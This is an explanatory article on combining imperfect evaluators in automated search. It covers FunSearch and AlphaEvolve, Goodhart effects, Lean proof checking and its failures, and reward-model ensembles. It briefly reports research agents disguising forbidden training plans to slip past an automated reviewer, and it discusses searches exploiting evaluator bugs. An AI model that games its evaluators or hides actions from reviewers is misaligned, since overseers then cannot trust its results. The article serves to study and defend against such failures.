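# Combining several imperfect evaluators in automated search

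## Searching with a score that is not the goal

In automated search, a program proposes many possible solutions (*candidates*) to a problem, scores each one, keeps the best and tries variations on them. Engineers and scientists use it to look for faster algorithms, new mathematical objects, proteins that bind to a target and, more recently, training methods that make language models behave better.

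Some goals have an *exact check*, a procedure that accepts a candidate only if it meets the stated requirement. Many others have only *proxy evaluators*, procedures whose scores usually correlate with meeting the goal but can be high for a candidate that misses it. A search that tries thousands of candidates against a proxy tends to find some that score well without being good. People have therefore combined several imperfect evaluators, hoping that one will reject bad candidates that another accepts.

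### The loop

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, is a fairly simple example. The user supplies a function that scores candidates and a starting program, which can be trivial. FunSearch draws two programs from its database, favouring high scorers, and puts them into a prompt for a large language model (LLM), which writes a new version. An evaluator runs the new program. If it crashes, takes too long or gives invalid output, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise FunSearch stores it in the database with its score, and later prompts can include it. The database holds several separate populations. Periodically, the system empties the worse half of the populations and restarts each one from a good program in a surviving population, which keeps the search from settling too early on one idea.

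Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tried FunSearch on cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three of which lie on a line, on a grid with three positions in each dimension and lines that wrap around the edges. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. The LLM rewrote only one short function, which ranked the points. Fixed code then went through the points in that order and added each one that did not form a line with two already in the set. The score was the size of the finished set. In eight dimensions, the search found a cap set of 512 points, compared with 496 for the largest previously known. Their results took on the order of a million LLM samples.

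AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, runs the same loop on a larger scale. It evolves whole files of code instead of a single function, and it can optimize several scores at once. It needs only thousands of LLM samples, so Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, could use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate. Users can reduce this computation by arranging the tests in a cascade, where a candidate reaches the harder tests only after doing well on the easier ones. Later engineering work has changed the loop little. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system compiles, scores and ranks the new code, then returns only top-ranked correct programs to the database.

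Such a search can optimize against its evaluator much harder than the number of LLM calls suggests. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that were themselves search procedures. Each program ran for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and received the score of the best object it found. One LLM call could therefore lead to a search through millions of constructions, any of which might exploit a weakness in the scoring.

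### Goals with an exact check, and goals without

The cap-set evaluator checks the full definition of a cap set. It returns the size of the set if no three points lie on a line, and nothing otherwise. Unless that code has a bug, only a cap set of 512 points can score 512, however many candidates the search tries.

The same paper has a second, superficially similar case, online bin packing, in which the score is only a proxy for the goal. The task is to find a rule that puts items into as few fixed-size bins as possible while the items are still arriving. The evaluator counts the bins exactly, but only for the lists of items it has been given, and a useful rule has to pack unseen lists. The proxy turned out to be a good one. After the search had ended, Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried the evolved rule on four standard benchmark sets, and it beat the usual "best fit" rule on all of them.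 On the set with the shortest lists, it used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.81% for best fit. On the set with the longest lists, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%.

A search often needs a proxy even when its goal can be checked exactly, because a bare pass or fail doesn't show which failing candidates are closer to passing. For this reason, Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search for proofs outside FunSearch's scope, although a proof checker can settle whether a finished proof is valid. Georgiev and colleagues had a milder form of this difficulty when searching for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. Scoring a configuration by the distances between cylinders worked better than counting the ones that touched. In such a set-up, the *search score*, which the search tries to improve, is a proxy, and the exact check can serve as a *gate*, a pass-or-fail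 condition that disqualifies any candidate that fails it, whatever its search score.

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, mostly has no such gate. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers want to know whether a model will take misaligned actions once deployed, but cannot safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. Researchers instead measure answers on honesty tests, signals inside the network, and results on weaker and safer models. They must then judge, without clear criteria, what those measurements imply for the deployed system, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement on such questions is often wrong in systematic ways.

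Parts of the field are easier to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to search for training methods against deception, sycophancy and eight other failures. This was possible because public benchmarks for these failures exist, though they write that the benchmarks are only proxies for misalignment in deployment.

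Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the gap between the two as

Δ = r* − r̃,

where r* is the true objective and r̃ the proxy reward. Their explanation of the gap is compression: an evaluator squeezes many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can come out with the same score. A search that climbs r̃ has no reason to prefer the valid one, and will take whichever is easier to produce.

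### Four ways a proxy comes apart from the goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimization. It distinguishes four kinds, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Write the proxy as M = G + noise, where G is the goal. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G, but it has probably been lucky too. If G and the noise are independent and both follow bell curves, the real part of a candidate's lead over the average is, in expectation, the fraction

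var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)).

This fraction tends to fall as a search goes on, because the survivors become more alike in G while the noise stays the same size. For example, each of Chen and colleagues' winning methods had the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so its score is biased upwards. If all 150 had been equally good, with independent bell-curve noise, the winner would still have scored more than two and a half standard deviations of noise above its true value.

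Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to overcome, by using Bayes' rule to discount high scores. The two claims are compatible because discounting corrects the estimate of how good the winner is, but if every candidate's score is equally noisy, it does not change the ranking, and the same lucky candidate still wins.

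*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates outside the range where people had observed the link between proxy and goal. In some of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive, but the evaluator tested it only at separate points, and the search exploited the gaps between those points. This kind is harder to foresee than the regressional kind because the proxy may work well on every typical candidate and fail suddenly on the optimized ones.

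*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy does not cause the goal, so raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, a network that learns to predict how people would rate an answer. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length, and a search that maximizes its score then finds longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve this category for cases where someone intervenes on the system rather than only selecting from what already exists. A search arguably does both, because it selects the best candidates and then writes new ones modeled on them, which is closer to intervention.

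*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study it in 2022 because its models were too weak to manipulate their evaluator, and warned that its results might not hold once models could. By 2026, Chen and colleagues had found research agents disguising forbidden training plans to get them past an automated reviewer, but in only eight of 1,601 cases.

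The amount of harm depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model, M = G + error. The effect is weak when the errors are normally distributed. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are much more common. The correlation between proxy and goal then becomes negative among the top scorers, and picking the highest score is worse than picking a merely high one. An evaluator with an exploitable bug is probably closer to this second case, because its scores are nearly right for almost every candidate but very wrong for a few, which a hard search is likely to find.

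### Five defences

An *ensemble* merges the scores of several evaluators into one, by the mean, the minimum or another rule. If the evaluators make different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel, or one evaluator's low score reduces the merged score of a candidate that another overrates. The search optimizes the merged score directly, so no part of the ensemble is hidden from it, and every evaluator must run on every candidate. Chen and colleagues' agents optimized a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve on even one of them.

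A *held-out test* is an evaluation that people keep out of the search and use only on candidates already chosen. A candidate that leads because of quirks in the search score should lose its lead on this test. Novikov and colleagues did this for code that divides up large matrix multiplications. They used half of the input shapes they had collected for the search and the other half to test the result. Each use of a held-out test takes about as much machine time as an ordinary evaluation. The search gets no information from the test as long as nobody uses the results to guide it. But each result that influences a choice reveals a little about the test, and with enough uses the test becomes one more search score.

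A *downstream test* is a trial of the candidate in its intended use, or close to it. It avoids most of the evaluators' simplifications, so it can expose errors that those simplifications cause. Novikov and colleagues evolved a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, using only a simulator to score candidates during the search. They then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used and deployed it across the whole fleet, where it recovered 0.7% of computing resources on average. Few such tests are possible because each one requires real use, in this case deployment across a company's machines. For a model that might be dangerous, the most informative trial should not be run at all.

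*Evaluator updating* means changing or retraining an evaluator after candidates turn up that exploit it. It fixes flaws that nobody foresaw, but only after the search has found them. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments and describe such updating as routine. Users would launch a run, watch it, notice that a rising score was meaningless, and restart with a modified set-up. The next run searches directly against the repaired evaluator and can start exploiting any flaws that remain. Each update requires an expert's diagnosis and a new run, which may take days and thousands of LLM calls. Wang and colleagues add that an evaluator and a model that keep adapting to each other often settle on shared blind spots, which would make a long series of repairs look more successful than it was.

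A *spot check* is an expert's examination of a sample of the candidates that the automatic evaluators accepted. An expert can notice faults that nobody thought to test for. The verdicts affect the search only if people feed them back. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to be careful about this, arguing that optimizing for human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Spot checks also take skilled people's time. Chen and colleagues paid $150 an hour to the researchers who proposed rival methods, while an AI agent cost about $4 an hour to run. At a ratio like that, people can examine only a small part of what a search produces. Novikov and colleagues had experts check a single result, a faster version of the attention computation in language models. The search had compared each change with the original code on random inputs, and the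 experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

Combining these defences helps only to the extent that they fail on different candidates. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each suggest a model is safe. The papers look like overwhelming evidence if treated as independent, but if all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, they provide little more evidence than one. Combined evaluators can likewise have a *shared blind spot*, a kind of bad candidate that all of them pass. The number of defences in a search is therefore a poor guide to how safe its winner is. Judging that requires knowing which bad candidates each defence caught that the others missed, and which got past all of them.

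## What an exact check guarantees, and what several imperfect checks can

Proof checking is probably the clearest example of an exact check, and AI systems now use it in large-scale searches. This makes it a useful standard for judging combinations of weaker evaluators.

### Checking a proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check. Users rarely write out every logical step. They call *tactics*, small programs that look for the steps and assemble them into a complete formal proof. A small piece of code, the *kernel*, then checks that proof against the rules of logic and does nothing else. The Lean Language Reference notes that bugs in tactics do not threaten the system's soundness, because the kernel must still check whatever a tactic builds.

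The same goes for a proof that a language model writes after a billion failed attempts. If the kernel's rules are sound and its code implements them correctly, its false acceptance rate is zero, so it accepts no bad proofs even in a billion attempts. A larger search takes more computing time but adds no risk of a false result.

An exact check also works when no one can read the whole proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the help of the company's Claude model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could check. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

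How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict procedures. In everyday work, a mark in the editor showing that the kernel has accepted the proof is enough. A more careful user also lists the axioms the theorem depends on, which reveals any unfinished step because Lean treats it as an extra axiom. The strictest procedure uses a tool called comparator. Someone writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, runs it through the kernel again and confirms that it proves the trusted statement. This procedure is for proofs that might be designed to trick the system, which the manual says include AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. These proofs warrant the strictest check because rewarding a search for acceptance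 does nothing to discourage tricks, such as redefining a symbol so that an easier theorem looks like the requested one.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the statement says what people meant.

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 on a website that collects the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem had been open for about 30 years, and the proof was valid. But Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, told Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025) that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. The original, from a 1996 paper with three co-authors, was hard. Aristotle solved the other version, which Erdős asked alone in two little-known problem collections the following year and which turned out to be about as difficult as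 a competition problem. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the hard version both times and had written it down wrong.

The Lean version of the problem had a separate error, an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof happened not to use it. The statement came from a public collection of 7,559 formal statements described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 such misstatements. Some were translation mistakes, others came from conventions that mathematicians take for granted, such as ignoring trivial cases, and a few were already in the source.

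An audit of 100 statements from the collection, most of them solved problems or routine tests of definitions, found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven had become slightly different problems that were no easier, and four could not be proved as written. The other three were weaker than intended, and only these could make a failed search look successful.

The chance that a particular problem is misstated stays the same however many proofs a search tries. But a search across thousands of problems tends to settle more of the misstated ones, because they are often easier than the problems that were intended. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* use this to find errors by regularly running automated provers on the whole collection, trying to prove and disprove each statement. When they inspect the results, they mostly find misstatements.

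A specification can also be correct but cover less than its users assume. In *Who watches the watchers*, kirancodes ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds software malformed input, on a compression library that had been formally verified in Lean. The fuzzer found two bugs, neither of which contradicted anything the library's developers had proved. One could crash the code that reads archive files, which no theorem covered. The other was in the Lean runtime, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

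Something similar happened with OpenAI's proof, released in September 2026, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. The company published both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but the kernel checked only that code, so the check gives no assurance about the argument in the paper.

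Finally, the checker can have a bug. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it because its kernel mishandled certain nested data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report, according to skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

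Comparator did not protect against this bug, because it relied on the same kernel. An independently written checker, nanoda, did not have the bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advised users who might face malicious proofs to update both. This matters for any combination of evaluators, because two checkers with different bugs will almost never both accept an ordinary bad proof, but someone who knows both bugs, or a search that has found them, can exploit both in a single proof.

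All these errors are in the statement, its definitions or the checker, which stay fixed while the search runs. People can examine them once, and a repair covers every later candidate. Few automated research systems have a comparable check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 runnable systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found only one with an externally validated check inside its loop. That system predated language-model agents.

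### Passing several imperfect checks

Without an exact check, how much does it mean that a candidate has passed several imperfect ones? Let *g* be the share of candidates that are good, and suppose for now that good candidates always pass. Each check also passes a bad candidate with probability *p*, its false acceptance rate. If the checks make their mistakes independently, a bad candidate passes all *k* of them with probability *p*^*k*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a candidate which passed them all is good is

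g / (g + (1 − g)p^k).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are good, and each check accepts every good candidate and 10% of the bad ones that reach it. The first check accepts the 100 good candidates and 990 of the 9,900 bad ones, so only 9% of the accepted candidates are good. A second check reduces the bad candidates to 99, which raises the share of good ones to 50%. A third leaves about ten bad candidates and raises the share to 91%.

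Real checks also reject some good candidates. If each check passes a good candidate 90% of the time, again independently, only about 73 of the 100 good candidates pass all three, and 88% of the accepted candidates are good. That loss is modest when the search can easily produce more candidates.

Independence between the checks matters much more. Suppose that 2% of the bad candidates (198) pass every check, and that each check still has a false acceptance rate of 0.1 overall. The remaining bad candidates then pass each check about 8% of the time. Three checks eliminate nearly all of those but none of the 198, so 33% of the accepted candidates are good instead of 91%. Adding any number of checks of the same kind cannot raise that share above 34%. One extra check that caught half of the 198 would raise the limit to 50%.

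The 2% will also probably rise, because the search will vary whatever passed the checks, including the candidates in the shared blind spot. If those candidates come to make up 20% of the bad ones, the ceiling falls to about 5%. Each check's false acceptance rate would then be at least 0.2, but anyone who had measured it on candidates from before the search would still believe it was 0.1.

Drawing more candidates does not raise the ceiling either. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a good candidate after *N* independent draws, when the final choice is a random one of those accepted:

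(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here *s* is the probability that a draw is accepted, and *a* is the probability that it is both accepted and good. The second factor is the probability that at least one draw is accepted. It approaches 1 as *N* grows, which leaves *a*/*s*, the share of accepted candidates that are good. A larger sample makes the search more likely to return a candidate without making that candidate more likely to be good.

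### How the size of the search matters

A false acceptance rate of 0.001 sounds low. Three independent checks at 0.1 would achieve it. Yet among 1,000 bad candidates, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%,

and among 10,000 it is above 99.99%. In a search of a million samples, like FunSearch's for cap sets, such a filter would let through about a thousand bad candidates if nearly all the samples were bad.

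How much harm false acceptances do depends on how many good candidates the search also finds. A thousand false acceptances would do little harm among 100,000 good candidates. But people often use automated search on problems where good candidates are extremely rare or may not exist. If the search can't reach any, everything it accepts is bad, and a larger search only accepts more bad candidates.

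To keep the chance of even one false acceptance among a million bad candidates down to 1%, the combined false acceptance rate would have to be about one in 100 million. In theory, eight independent checks, each with a false acceptance rate of 0.1, would achieve this. To confirm it with 95% confidence, an experimenter would have to run about 300 million known bad candidates through the combined checks without a single false acceptance. Butler and Finelli described essentially this problem for safety-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at very high levels of reliability, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments. A proof checker avoids the difficulty because the case for its reliability rests on logic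 and inspection of a small program, rather than on counting its failures.

### Averaging scores

Many evaluators give a score instead of a verdict, and the usual way to combine them is to take the mean. Suppose that *k* evaluators have errors of the same variance, and that any two of them have errors with correlation *r*. The variance of the mean error is then (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of a single evaluator. Independent evaluators would give 1/k, so the correlated group is worth

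k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Nine evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.8. However many more join, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which in this case is two.

Correlated errors limit how much averaging can do against regressional Goodhart, the tendency of top scorers to have been lucky. If an evaluator's noise has the same variance as the real differences between candidates, and both are normally distributed, then on average half of a candidate's measured lead over the mean is real. Averaging nine evaluators with independent errors raises that share to 90%, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to only 64%. Replacing two of the nine with evaluators of a quite different kind would probably help more than adding twenty similar ones.

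### Why the highest score misleads

The candidate with the highest score usually got there partly through lucky measurement error. That luck wouldn't carry over to a new measurement, so the score usually overstates the candidate's value. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. If the candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, it averages about 3.2 standard deviations of the error with 1,000 candidates and about 4.9 with a million.

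Averaging the nine correlated evaluators described earlier would reduce the overstatement for 1,000 candidates from 3.2 to about 2.4 in the same units. The remaining overstatement would be predictable enough to subtract.

Heavy-tailed errors are much worse. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* falls only as 1/*x*². The largest of 1,000 errors will then typically be around 30, and the largest of a million around 1,000. If real quality varies much less than that, an extreme score is almost entirely due to error. The expected quality of a candidate with such a score is only average, so a very extensive search does no better than picking at random.

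Averaging the scores is a poor defence against one faulty evaluator. If a bug makes one of nine evaluators overrate a candidate by 90 points, the mean still rises by 10, which may easily be enough for the candidate to win. Taking the minimum score would stop this candidate, unless the other eight evaluators overrated it too, but it would also reject good candidates that any one of the nine underrated.

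Restraining the search may not help either. Developers who train a language model against a learned reward often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the *KL divergence* between the two models' distributions of answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) warns that with heavy-tailed errors this penalty can fail to prevent a complete loss of real improvement. A rough calculation shows how. Let the trained model behave like the original, except that with a small probability ε it gives an answer that the reward overrates by M/ε. Its average reward goes up by M, however small ε is, while its average quality hardly changes. The penalty is roughly

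ε × log(ε / q),

where *q* is the probability that the original model would have given such an answer. If the errors follow a power law, *q* shrinks only as a power of ε, so the penalty vanishes as ε goes to zero. If large errors are exponentially rare, *q* shrinks so fast that the penalty stays at about M or more.

This shows that such a model can exist. Whether training finds it is less clear and depends on how the training proceeds. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the model is more likely to move far from the original, possibly improving in real quality as well. A reward with an upper limit or thin-tailed errors prevents the failure. An evaluator's behavior on its worst candidates is therefore more useful to know than its average accuracy, which is what people usually report.

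In Iyengar's data, the reliability of the highest scores varied widely from task to task. He generated pools of 4 to 64 answers to each question and submitted the one scored highest by Weaver, which combines many weak evaluators into a single score. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the submitted answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when LLM judges accepted or rejected the answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, worse than a single call to one judge.

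### Do evaluators fail independently?

The classic experiment on this question tested programs rather than evaluators. Engineers had proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on the answer. The predicted gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

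Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately, and each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

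If the versions had failed independently at those individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight versions failed together. Still, the table of failures implies that about four-fifths of all individual failures happened on tests where every other version was right, so the versions could correct one another quite often, though much less reliably than the theory had predicted.

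The programmers had not copied from one another. All the common faults found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 180 degrees or of zero, but not for both. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips more readily than common misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, common faults make up a larger share of the remaining faults after each round of filtering.

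Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one fairly small program, and wrote that voting could still work with more versions and a model that allowed for common failures. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. N-version programming is now getting another look because language models have made extra versions easy to produce (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026).

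Language models may be less independent than the students were. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and it was about as high without the questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for averaged scores, three such models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people count as 1.9 to 2.5.

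Some of this comes from shared origins. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so choosing the best available judges for an ensemble tends to mean choosing judges that make the same mistakes. However, the measure treats all wrong answers alike, and some of the agreement may arise because good models tend to choose wrong answers that are nearly right.

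Judging candidates differs somewhat from forecasting and answering questions, but Iyengar's results on judges support the same conclusion, at least in mathematics. He analyzed the verdicts of eight LLM judges on MATH-500 answers, including 11,015 wrong ones. A randomly chosen judge accepted a wrong answer about 51% of the time. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more of the eight. The actual share was a third.

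Taking more votes therefore did not help there. Iyengar compared a single call to a random judge with a majority vote over nine calls. The vote raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. A majority vote makes accepted answers less trustworthy whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. On GPQA, however, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidate answers per question, raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points. Finding out whether combining the same judges helped required labelled examples from each task.

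### Resampling until the tests pass

A simple example of search against an imperfect check is having a model write programs until one passes the unit tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied how much this could improve a weak model's results. For each task in the HumanEval benchmark, they sampled at least 200 programs from each model and accepted those that passed the benchmark's original tests. They then ran the accepted programs on a much larger set of hidden tests.

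Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Some would have been less reliable with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o, then a leading model, was with one. Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if computing was free, because tasks that need many attempts are harder, and a program that passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the value of a right one, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

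Later work has reproduced the ceiling with other tasks and checks. Iyengar found that 10,000 attempts by a small Llama model included a correct answer to 98% of 128 mathematics problems, but an evaluator that chose the most common answer was right on only about 43%.

He also found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This can be consistent with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, because he measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. If the tests pass wrong programs at the rates he found, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong but only 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

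That is reassuring only if the better model produces more good candidates. On a problem it can barely solve, it may produce as few good candidates as the weak model did on easier problems, while its bad candidates pass twenty times as often. With 10% good candidates and a false acceptance rate of 31%, nearly three-quarters of the accepted programs would be wrong. A false acceptance rate measured with an older model can be badly out of date. For evaluators that give scores, Iyengar found that resetting the passing mark for each model removed the difference. A fixed set of unit tests has no passing mark to adjust, so the remedy is to write better tests.

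## Several judges scoring one language model

Training a language model to give better answers is also a search against a proxy, which has usually been the score from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Using several reward models at once was an obvious defence against Goodhart effects. Researchers have tested this approach, and later panels of LLM judges, in some detail.

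### A gold score hidden from the search

To find when quality stops improving as the score rises, experimenters need a separate measure of quality, and asking people about every answer is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers instead treated the preferences of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers, without using those scores in the optimization.

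They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the proxy's top scorer wins. In *reinforcement learning*, the language model itself changes over many small steps, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The researchers measured the distance from the original model by the KL divergence. For best-of-n this is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing among 60,000 answers gives a divergence of only about 10. With *d* for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

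d(α − βd)

for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning. Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola, which peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at the original model's level at twice that distance. The other curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and takes about 2.7 times that distance to fall back to the original level. The proxy score kept rising past both peaks. The researchers had chosen the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

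Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy could not have produced this shape, because the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Either the errors had a different distribution or there was another Goodhart effect, such as extremal Goodhart.

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. A penalty on the KL divergence worked like stopping early. It kept the model closer to the original but did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

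The 2022 experiments left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They found that the highest achievable gain grows roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, and that the KL divergence at which the gain peaks grows as log *M*. They tested from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), that 500-fold increase would raise it by only about 40%, so collecting more labels is a slow way to make a proxy safe to optimize.

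### Merging reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried an ensemble instead. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They compared three rules for merging the scores *R*₁ to *R*ₖ. The first is the mean,

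R̄ = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ.

The worst-case rule takes the lowest score,

min Rᵢ,

and the last subtracts a penalty for disagreement, the variance of the scores multiplied by a constant λ:

R̄ − λ × (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)².

Suppose five reward models all give one answer a 3, and give another answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9. The second answer has the higher mean, 3.4 to 3, because one reward model gave it a 9. The worst-case rule ranks the first answer higher, 3 to 2. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 also ranks the first answer higher, because it lowers the second answer's score to about −0.5.

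The rules are closer relatives than they look. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the usual ones as limits or truncations of a single expression. One expression with this property is

−τ log((1/k) Σ exp(−Rᵢ/τ)).

It becomes the mean when τ is very large and the minimum when τ is very small. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing how much to lower a candidate's score when the judges disagree.

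Coste and colleagues used a gold model of 7 billion parameters and, in half of their experiments, flipped 25% of its labels to imitate the disagreement among human annotators. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model's without flipped labels, and up to about 75% higher with them (the abstract gives 70%). Some of that gain presumably arises because the single reward models' gold scores had declined by then. Gold scores did not decline under the worst-case rule or the disagreement penalty, but they did under the mean when labels were flipped.

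The ensembles did less well under reinforcement learning, where the two conservative rules reduced the decline but didn't stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop the decline, and that penalty also limited real improvement. Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can effectively counter overoptimization.

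### Errors that every member shares

Two months later, a Google team reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). The team used preferences from people rather than from a gold model. They also varied *pretraining*, the stage in which a network learns general language before it is trained to score answers, which Coste and colleagues had kept fixed. They pretrained the same network from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

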